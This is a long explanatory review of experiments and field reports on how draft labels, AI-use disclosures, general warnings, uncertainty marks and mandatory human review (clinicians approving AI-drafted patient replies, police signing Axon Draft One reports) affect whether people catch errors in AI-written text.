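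The penalty also held whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to the abstract of the original article, *The transparency dilemma*. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

Atlassian found a similar penalty in a separate experiment with 961 office workers in March and April 2026. They all evaluated the same email from an imaginary colleague, but the note explaining how the colleague had produced it varied. Workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project when the note disclosed AI use. When the note said AI had helped to support the team and client, 51% would recommend the colleague, compared with 43% when it said AI had saved time. Both results were worse than when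 AI use wasn't mentioned. The perception of laziness almost disappeared in workplaces that celebrate AI use.

Undisclosed AI assistance tends to make the writer look better. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), about 10,000 people rated political paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and their writers 7.8 points more confident. So the head of parks has a reason to polish the memo with AI and another reason not to mention it.

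A loss of trust might be acceptable if it led readers to find more errors. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 505 people in the United States. Each participant rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma. All groups rated comments from the same pool, but the stated author differed between groups.

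| Stated author | Average logic rating for fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None given | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Readers were no harder on bad arguments labeled as AI than on unlabeled ones. They were much more lenient when a human was named as the main author, and they finished about three minutes sooner. They rated sound comments similarly under every label. If the same happens in offices, putting a colleague's name on the parks memo may do more harm than leaving "AI" off it. But these readers were judging strangers' comments, and a director may know which colleagues are careless.

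More detailed notices may prompt some checking. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short news articles with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. After each article, readers could spend a token to see its source, and after each batch they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| Notice | Articles whose source readers checked | Would subscribe |
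|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 46% | 28% |

Trust seems to have fallen as scrutiny rose, but the evidence is thin. The analysis covers 34 people, after the researchers excluded six who had missed or not read a notice they were told to read. Everyone read the articles without notices first and believed that tokens were limited, so some people may have saved tokens early and spent them later. In interviews, 22 people attributed their checking to interest in the topic and 19 to trust. The detailed notice also included a statement that a human had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors, so its effect can't be attributed solely to the extra detail about AI.

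### Would a status label avoid the penalty?

Schilke and Reimann's explanation of the penalty, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, suggests why a draft label might avoid it. In their 2026 experiment, disclosing AI use lowered trust because it made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the job and, in turn, less authentic.

"Early draft" seems likely to avoid each of those steps. Sending a draft is normal in an office. The word also implies that the author intends to do more work, whereas admitting to AI use can suggest that the author did less. And it doesn't make readers wonder whose judgement the memo contains. Atlassian's effort ratings fit this explanation, since they didn't fall when the label appeared.

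That advantage might not apply to an assistant's output, because Atlassian's label didn't mention AI. A label such as "AI draft, not yet checked" gives both the draft's origin and its status. A reader might penalise the head of parks because the draft came from AI, and ignore the warning that it hasn't been checked. No one seems to have tested a label that combines the two.

The closest evidence on labels for unchecked work comes from research on preprints, which are scientific papers released before other researchers have reviewed them for a journal. Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, asked non-scientists in Germany and the United States to rate the credibility of five research findings on a seven-point scale. Calling the findings preprints, with no explanation, made almost no difference. In the American group, preprints scored 4.58 and peer-reviewed articles 4.73.

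Wording that mentioned the missing check did lower credibility. In another American study, peer-reviewed findings scored 4.65, while findings described as preprints that "are not peer reviewed" scored 4.42. With a longer explanation of peer review, scores were between 4.31 and 4.39, not significantly different from the score with the short statement. For the parks memo, this suggests writing "mowing price not checked against the contract" instead of just "draft".

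Readers can also misunderstand a status word completely. One respondent in *Public understanding of preprints* thought "preprint" meant "ready and finished and ready to be printed". "Early draft" is harder to misread, but the director still can't tell from it whether the memo is incomplete, unchecked, doubtful or waiting for a signature.

Experts differ slightly on how much a short explanation achieves. Wingen and colleagues found small effects for short wordings. Alice Fleerackers, who studies how people understand preprints, told the University of Georgia that the label "doesn't seem to move the needle" even with a brief definition.

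Disclosing that work is preliminary may even make it more credible to some readers. *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* describes an experiment in which American adults read a news report that called COVID-19 research either a "preprint" or a "study". The wording had no overall effect on credibility, but among readers who noticed the disclosure, it made both the reporting and the scientists seem more credible. Among Republicans, though, the disclosure could also lower credibility by making the science seem uncertain.

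None of these studies measured whether people found more mistakes. The five findings that Wingen and colleagues used had all appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so their explanation lowered belief in work that had in fact passed peer review. A director could trust every labelled memo a little less without scrutinising any of them.

### An experiment that could settle it

Atlassian's experiment appears to be the only one so far to put a draft label on AI-polished work and measure how reviewers respond. A decisive follow-up would start with a set of documents like the parks memo, each in a plain and a polished version. The two versions would make the same claims at about the same length, so that the effect of polish could be separated from the effect of having more to read. Some documents would have a missing section, a wrong figure or an unsupported reason, and others would have no errors.

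The researchers would then show some reviewers only the draft label, some only the request for feedback, some both and some neither. They would also vary whether a colleague or an assistant had sent the document. With the two levels of polish, this makes 16 combinations. If the request worked alone and the label didn't, an assistant might do better to ask a question than to print a status line. If the label worked only when a colleague was the sender, we could infer little about assistants from Atlassian's result.

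The sound documents are essential because they show how often reviewers challenge correct figures. Suppose the label raised the catch rate from 39% to 50%. Reviewers would have become better at finding errors if they still wrongly challenged 5% of correct figures, but mostly just more suspicious if that share rose to 16%.

Reviewers would also need documents to check, such as the mowing contract and the fuel invoices, and checking would have to take time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test of this kind with AI models as reviewers. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. Under the instructions, each lookup used up three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. The AI reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. With one lookup, it chose the faulty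 line about twice as often as it would have by chance. Running the same test with people could show whether a label changes how many checks they make or which lines they check.

To test that, some documents would carry the label on the cover and others beside the doubtful passage. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes something like the second design, in which an assistant delivers a rough draft with comments marking where it is uncertain. Reviewers should see labelled and unlabelled documents mixed together, because labels can affect how people read the unlabelled ones. LeeYouk (2026) recounts in *Unspectacular Feed* that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found this with images. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims attached to them, but more receptive to false claims attached to human-made images.

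The researchers could also include a deliberately rough version with no label, since designers have long used roughness to invite criticism. But the roughness may still need explaining. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026) describes a sketching tool, SketchifAI, that its developers restricted to imperfect images so that users would keep exploring ideas. Some users who didn't know about the restriction mistook the results for technical glitches.

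This would take many more people than Atlassian had. Suppose polish lowers the catch rate from 50% to 39%, and the label restores half the loss. If each person reviewed one polished document, the researchers would need roughly 1,250 reviewers for labeled documents and 1,250 for unlabeled ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. Having each person review several documents would reduce the number of people needed and also show whether the effect lasts.

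A company that runs an assistant could then test the label in ordinary use by showing it to a random half of users. It could count how often users checked or challenged an answer in their next message, as Biswas and Lin did with existing chat logs. But that count would miss users who never write back, and it can't show whether a challenge was correct. The company would also have to check whether the errors remained in the final versions of some documents.

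## Do general warnings and uncertainty marks work as well?

Draft labels are still unusual on AI output, but the major chatbots carry general warnings, and researchers have built many ways to show how confident a system is in what it writes. Researchers have tested these warnings and uncertainty marks far more often than draft labels. Many of the experiments recorded whether people accepted wrong answers, which Atlassian's published results for its draft label don't show.

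Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this research with customer-service chatbots, medical assistants and workplace tools in mind. They separate reliance from two earlier steps that studies often merge with it. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which people can do and still miss the error. The finance director could doubt the mowing price, phone the contractor, hear last year's price from someone covering the desk, and sign the memo with the wrong number. A warning that prompted the director's doubt would have raised skepticism without correcting the memo.

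All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when a warning fails, the studies usually don't show whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and found nothing. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

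### The same warning on every answer

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the familiar wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected, and could change their answer. For a randomly chosen group, the feedback carried a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that students should check important information.

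The warning made no detectable difference. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with it and 15.3% of the time without it.

But the students were already ignoring most of the advice. On a scale where 0 means ignoring an adviser and 1 means following it completely, they averaged 0.15, half the 0.30 that a meta-analysis had found in earlier advice-taking experiments. A warning can't do much when people already give the advice so little weight, as Kıyak and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate is also imprecise: very roughly, its 95% confidence interval allows for a warning that cut the share of changed diagnoses to 8% or raised it to 32%. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial couldn't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

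Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, could measure this because they controlled how good the advice was. They recruited 400 people online to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

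One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second saw it with an added sentence reminding them to verify the advice, since the assistant might not have all the details of their situation. A third saw it with the model's less probable words highlighted, in red for probabilities below about 37% and in pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

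To distinguish better judgement from caution, Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. If people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, the ratio is 1.5. A warning that halves both rates, to 30% and 20%, halves overreliance but leaves the ratio at 1.5, because people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

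Bo and colleagues mostly found caution of this kind. On the logic questions, the highlighting and the unstated answer both made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also seemed to make them less likely to follow good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio on those questions, and nothing improved it for the jars.

The plainest measure did best, which is a little surprising given the review's conclusion about general warnings. But a reminder can prompt people to look harder, which helps if looking harder can reveal the error. Careful reading can reveal the flaw in an LSAT argument, but studying a photograph of chickpeas won't show how many are hidden behind the visible ones. If that explains the difference, a general warning might help the finance director notice that the overtime section gives no evidence for its explanation, but it wouldn't help with the mowing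 price, which looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

The improvement may also be due to chance, since the experiment had only two logic questions and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons. None of the additions significantly changed how often people's final answers were right. On the logic questions, people were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing GPT-4o's advice. They would have been right 62.1% of the time if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or GPT-4o had it.

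Each person in the reminder group saw the reminder only four times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. An office worker who uses an assistant every day may see the same line thousands of times a year. Bo and colleagues expect such reminders to work best on new or occasional users, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded.

In a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, described in a review by Blanchard and colleagues, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that AI had generated. More specific warnings seem to do better. In work by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), also covered in the review, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors on three kinds of task. The equivalent for the parks department might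 be a notice that the assistant often copies prices from notes without opening the contract.

### Doubt expressed in words

An assistant can also express doubt in the sentence that contains the answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people respond to dozens of such phrases in trivia answers. People could rely on the model's answer or look up the answer themselves.

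| Phrase introducing the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Small gaps between phrases mean little, because every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" probably differ by just four responses. But the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far larger than the effect of any general warning. People also relied on "I would answer", which expresses no particular confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure".

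Expressions of doubt also seem to work better in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while impersonal statements that there was some uncertainty were less effective. Perhaps readers took the impersonal version to mean that doctors disagree about the question, which is no reason to doubt the AI's answer in particular.

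Wording didn't solve the problem, though. People in Kim's experiment could search the web, and those who did were less likely to agree blindly. Yet people with the AI were less accurate overall than people without it, according to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). That comparison depends on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so it doesn't show that AI search makes people worse informed in general.

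Strong expressions of doubt are also risky. If 96% of people turn away from an answer that begins "I'm not sure, maybe it's", an assistant that hedges needlessly will turn them away from right answers too.

### Marks on the answer, its steps or its words

A long answer can contain both safe and doubtful claims, so one phrase at the start may be too general. However, Villavicencio and colleagues found that more specific marks can reduce caution.

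In one study, 192 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all had degrees, and none worked in medicine. With each question, they saw an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could follow links in the answer or use a Google search panel. Everyone saw the same text, but each of the four groups of 48 saw different marks on it.

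One group saw no marks. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, shown as a bar with a longer red segment for greater uncertainty. The researchers got this score by prompting the model to give a percentage with its answer.

The third group saw scores for the steps of the reasoning. The model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, then stated a percentage for each. The researchers adjusted these percentages with a published method that accounts for how the arguments bear on the central claim. People saw the result as a diagram with the claim in the middle, connected to the arguments.

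The fourth group saw uncertainty scores for single words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To score a word, the researchers took the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities and subtracted it from 1. If a word consisted of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mean would be about 0.71, so the word's uncertainty would be 29%. More uncertain words had a darker red background.

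| Marks on | Agreed with AI overall | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Only the word marks significantly changed overall agreement, and they increased it. People agreed about six percentage points more often with both right and wrong answers, so they became more accepting but no better at spotting errors. None of the marks significantly changed accuracy.

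Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the word marks reassured readers about individual words. When a paragraph has a few red words and the rest are pale, a reader may take each pale word as marked reliable. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Some participants said the marks helped them see where to check, while others called them "visual noise".

The marks may also mislead because the scores measure how predictable each word was, not whether the claim is true. When an assistant copies the mowing price from the notes, the notes make each digit highly predictable, so the wrong price would look pale. A harmless word might turn red just because "about" and "roughly" were similarly likely. If the finance director took red to mean "check this", the marks would direct attention away from the error.

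The step marks, by contrast, left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw them clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without marks, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also became less confident in their own answers, as did people who saw one score for the whole answer.

People who saw the diagram were less sure of themselves but still checked less. Villavicencio and colleagues think that the diagram served as a substitute for checking, because people could follow each argument, see its percentage and feel that they had examined the answer. Twelve participants in this group said they hadn't verified answers, compared with five who saw whole-answer scores and four who saw word marks. One explained that the tool had summarised all the key information. But the percentages came from the same model that had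 written the answer, so studying the diagram wasn't an independent check.

The bar, the diagram and the red words differed in format, in how the researchers computed the scores and in how finely they divided the answer, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of these differences. A diagram that marked whole paragraphs might also discourage checking. The scores were probably overconfident, because the researchers deliberately used the kind that current systems produce and didn't select answers whose scores were accurate. Better-calibrated scores might have helped, but the questions were hard enough that checking didn't guarantee success. One participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got half of the answers right.

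### Marks that say what to check

Marks work better when they point to what the reader will probably need to change. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers using an AI code-completion tool. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probability gave no benefit over plain code. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits, and they preferred it.

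Both versions put coloured marks on small pieces of code, so the size of the marked pieces can't explain the difference. The second version gave more useful information, because a programmer cares more about which line will need fixing than about whether the model nearly chose another variable name.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to long texts. The system lists the doubtful parts of an AI answer in order of priority. For each one, it explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check, such as searching a source or asking another model. It can flag single words, sentences, longer passages or relations between statements, such as two dates that don't fit together.

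Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens on 18 regular users of AI, aged 18 to 26, in a situation much like the finance director's. Participants had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five items. Each participant used U-Lens for one text and, for another, a simpler interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. These labels came from the same statistical model that U-Lens used to rank words, sentences and passages, so the study mainly compared ways of presenting doubt.

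| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without errors (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. With U-Lens, about 97% of checks went to items that contained errors, yet participants still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked. U-Lens seems to have largely solved the problem of choosing which items to check, but much of the difficulty of judging them correctly remained. Blanchard and colleagues describe this gap between attempting verification and succeeding at it.

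The success rate would probably be lower for the parks memo. Mei and colleagues used a small open model and excluded nearly flawless texts. Even with the simpler labels, 65% of checks found an item with an error. Only two of the memo's eighty figures are unchecked, and a ranking that works when errors are common can produce mostly false alarms when they are rare.

U-Lens also made some people pay less attention to unmarked text. One participant said of an unmarked sentence with an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, however, reported spending extra effort on the unmarked parts in case the system had missed something.

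### Making the check cheap

Knowing what to check doesn't help much if checking takes an hour. Blanchard and colleagues found that features that make verification easier, such as source citations, had more reliable effects. They contrast these with explanations, which can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In a 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

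Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways to help people check answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as a study's location or main finding. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read an AI-written explanation of the answer.

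| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People who read AI explanations missed more than half of the errors but accepted nearly every right answer, so overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups.

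The explanations were biased toward supporting the answers because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each one, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway. A model instructed to argue both sides might mislead people less. Still, participants had been told that a different AI would judge whether each answer was correct, and they seem to have deferred to it.

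The retrieved paragraphs worked better because they gave people evidence to judge for themselves. People with the paragraphs took 28% less time per judgement than people with the full article and, by this calculation, caught at least as many errors. At these speeds, checking all eighty figures in the memo would take about 44 minutes with the right paragraphs and 61 minutes with full documents. But short extracts may be less suitable for checking summaries and lists. On those, people with paragraphs were somewhat less accurate than people with the full article, although the difference wasn't significant. A claim about why overtime rose, for example, might depend on evidence spread across a year of rotas.

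*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), a more elaborate design, did less well. Its interface splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the source papers. It shows which of the answer's claims have no support and which relevant claims in the papers the answer has left out. A tool with that second feature could compare the parks memo with the notes and show that the memo had left out "playground repairs, ask Marta".

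The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who edited two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, one using PaperTrail and the other using ordinary source citations. Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 with citations. But they left about as much of the draft unchanged, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations on a measure where 1 means no edits.

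Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour, and time pressure may explain much of it. Participants were asked to finish each task in about 20 minutes, but the system responded slowly, and they found PaperTrail cluttered and significantly harder to use. One said the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. The measure may also exaggerate the gap, because it counts edits rather than errors. Another participant made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to verify the text, and would have been scored as relying on the draft completely.

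Even convenient checking tools have little effect on people who don't intend to use them. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and let them consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people always checked and others never did. This depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the chatbot's answer. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style.

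### Which features change behaviour?

Across these experiments, people checked more effectively when a mark pointed to a particular passage and came with a reason to doubt it and a quick way to check it. Location doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Highlighting improbable words is very precise, but it didn't help programmers, didn't improve people's judgement of GPT-4o's advice and made people more willing to accept medical answers. The reason for doubt and the quick check probably matter more, though no experiment has tested each feature separately. U-Lens added all three at once, and only 18 people used it.

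The quick check also has to use evidence from outside the answer. Retrieved paragraphs provided this, but the reasoning diagram and the AI explanation gave people more of a model's own opinion and led them to check less or miss more errors. For the mowing price, a useful mark might read "copied from notes, not compared with the contract" and link to the contract page that lists the price, so the director could check it in under a minute.

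That would be a draft label rather than an uncertainty mark, and a similar label could cover the fuel cost. U-Lens and the word highlights probably wouldn't flag that figure, because they estimate uncertainty from signals produced while the model writes.

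## What happens where AI drafts must be approved by a person?

In some jobs, AI output remains a draft until a person approves it. A doctor has to approve the AI's reply before it goes to the patient, a police officer has to sign the AI's report, and a programmer has to accept the AI's code before it becomes part of a product. These people know without a label that the work needs their approval. If knowing that were enough to make them check it, they should catch most serious errors.

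### Doctors who know they are reading a draft

Some clinics use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. The doctor can edit the draft, discard it or send it as it is. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

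At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. If they added no errors of their own, their review reduced the share of faulty replies from 22% to about 15%.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing anything. But epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 failed to deal with each error. So for each faulty draft, at least four doctors edited the text but left the error in.

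Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. If serious errors are rarer in real clinics, doctors there may be even less alert. But unlike the doctors in the simulation, they know their patients and their mistakes have real consequences, which may make them more careful.

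The study had no comparison group. All the doctors knew they were reviewing AI drafts, so the study can't show whether they would have caught fewer errors if they hadn't known. No doctors answered the same messages without a draft either, and a tired doctor writing from scratch might also miss a blood clot.

Evidence from real clinics looks more reassuring at first. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts overall. That share rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the AI.

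Doctors who discard most drafts aren't approving everything, but they may discard them for being long-winded, since the drafts were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the AI used 103 words to answer a patient about knee and elbow pain, and the physician's version had 59. Researchers commonly measured how much of a draft clinicians changed, but the simulation shows why that is weak evidence of whether they removed the errors.

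Careful review also uses up the time that the drafts are supposed to save. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations and warns that errors can make the drafts take more time than they save. A clinic that bought the software to save time may therefore accept quick approvals.

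### When review removes the notice

The patient can't see how carefully the doctor read the draft. California regulates what patients are told about AI use through Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. When a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must say so and explain how to reach a human. Letters and emails must carry the notice at the beginning, and online chats must display it throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the requirement as existing law in August 2026.

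The law doesn't require the notice if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Its text, which AGORA reproduces, doesn't define review further or require the provider to change anything, consult the patient's record or document the check.

The doctors in the simulation reviewed all 18 replies. If they had been writing to real patients in California, it seems that none of the replies would have needed a notice, including those that were still wrong. A commentary on LexBlog warns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security and advises clinics not to let review become a formality.

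A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that had no such exemption. Under that version, a reviewed message would have kept its AI notice, and the notice could have added that a provider had reviewed it. Patients could then have distinguished a reviewed AI message from one that a doctor wrote alone, whereas both arrive unmarked under the law as passed.

Some software already produces the double notice. The reply about knee and elbow pain ended with a line stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. But in the published example, that line already appears below the AI's draft, before the physician edited it. If a template inserts the line, the line shows only that the clinic expects a review.

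The exemption may still do some good. Disclosing AI use tends to reduce trust, so clinics have a reason to avoid AI notices, which they can do by having a professional read each message. Even a review that catches a third of serious errors probably helps a patient more than a general warning on a message that nobody has read.

The exemption for published text in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding, since the review must cover the substance and someone must take legal responsibility for publishing. A local newspaper that used AI to write an article on the town budget would still have to label it if an editor corrected only the punctuation, but could leave the label off if the editor examined the figures and the argument. Readers would have to trust that this review had happened, because a missing label doesn't show how well the article was checked.

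### The safeguards in police reports

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells American police a program with more elaborate safeguards, called Draft One. It turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a written report. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the program uses a variant of ChatGPT and works only from what people said, not from the video. The officer has to add anything that nobody said aloud, such as a gesture or a smell.

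Axon's user guide describes these safeguards:

| Safeguard | How it works | Can a department change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | A bracketed INSERT note marks missing information, and the officer can't submit a report that still contains one | Not listed as a setting |
| Planted errors | The program adds absurd sentences, and the officer can't submit or copy the report until they are gone | Yes, it can turn them on or off |
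| Minimum edit | The officer must change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Yes, it can turn this off or make it advisory |
| Sign-off | The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail | Only the wording |
| Restricted incidents | The program is unavailable for felonies and arrests by default | Yes |

The blanks are very close to a good draft label because each one shows exactly where information is missing and what is needed, and disappears when someone supplies it. An Axon interviewee in *Reporting Live* also calls them a "proofreading check", since an officer who tries to submit an unread report will encounter one. But a blank marks only a gap that the software has detected. If the software transcribes a street name incorrectly, the report contains the wrong street, with no blank to mark the error. EFF also points out that officers can quickly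 delete the blanks without adding anything.

The planted errors test whether the officer has looked at the text. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. Someone skimming the draft could notice that and still miss a wrong number plate. A similarly absurd error occurred by accident in Heber City, Utah, where the software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. A plausible mistake wouldn't have taught the department the importance of correcting the drafts, but a sergeant told a television station that this one did, as Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts.

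The minimum edit has the weakness the doctors' results would predict. Axon counts moved words as changed words, so an officer could meet a 10% threshold on a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word passage. The rule also requires officers to alter drafts that are already accurate, which might introduce mistakes.

The officer's signature is the last step. In the version for departments that keep their reports in another company's system, officers can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the program asks them to sign.

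### How departments use them

Several of these safeguards are optional, so their effect depends on what each department chooses. In Colorado, the Arvada and Westminster police turned the planted errors off, while Frederick and Wheat Ridge used them, according to Westword (2025). Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) summarises Tekendra Parmar's investigation for *Mother Jones*. The investigation found that many departments trying Draft One didn't disclose that AI had helped to write their reports, and that some had turned off the tools that would have shown it.

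The Frederick department kept the planted errors but turned off the automatic disclosure at the end of each report. A sergeant told Axon, in an email that EFF obtained, that the department could then no longer find its AI-drafted reports by searching for "Draft One". The police in Lafayette, Indiana, who didn't require a disclosure, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of such reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, did require one and found more than 3,000 AI-drafted reports from December 2024 to March 2025.

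A review step enforced by software can also fail. EFF reports that Axon told Frederick about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards against unread reports at least three times.

None of this shows how many errors officers catch. When EFF published its investigation in 2025, there was no practical way to find out, because Draft One didn't keep the AI's original text. An Axon product manager said "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", explaining that the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. With only the signed report, an auditor couldn't tell how many mistakes an officer had corrected, or whether the officer or the AI had introduced the ones that remained.

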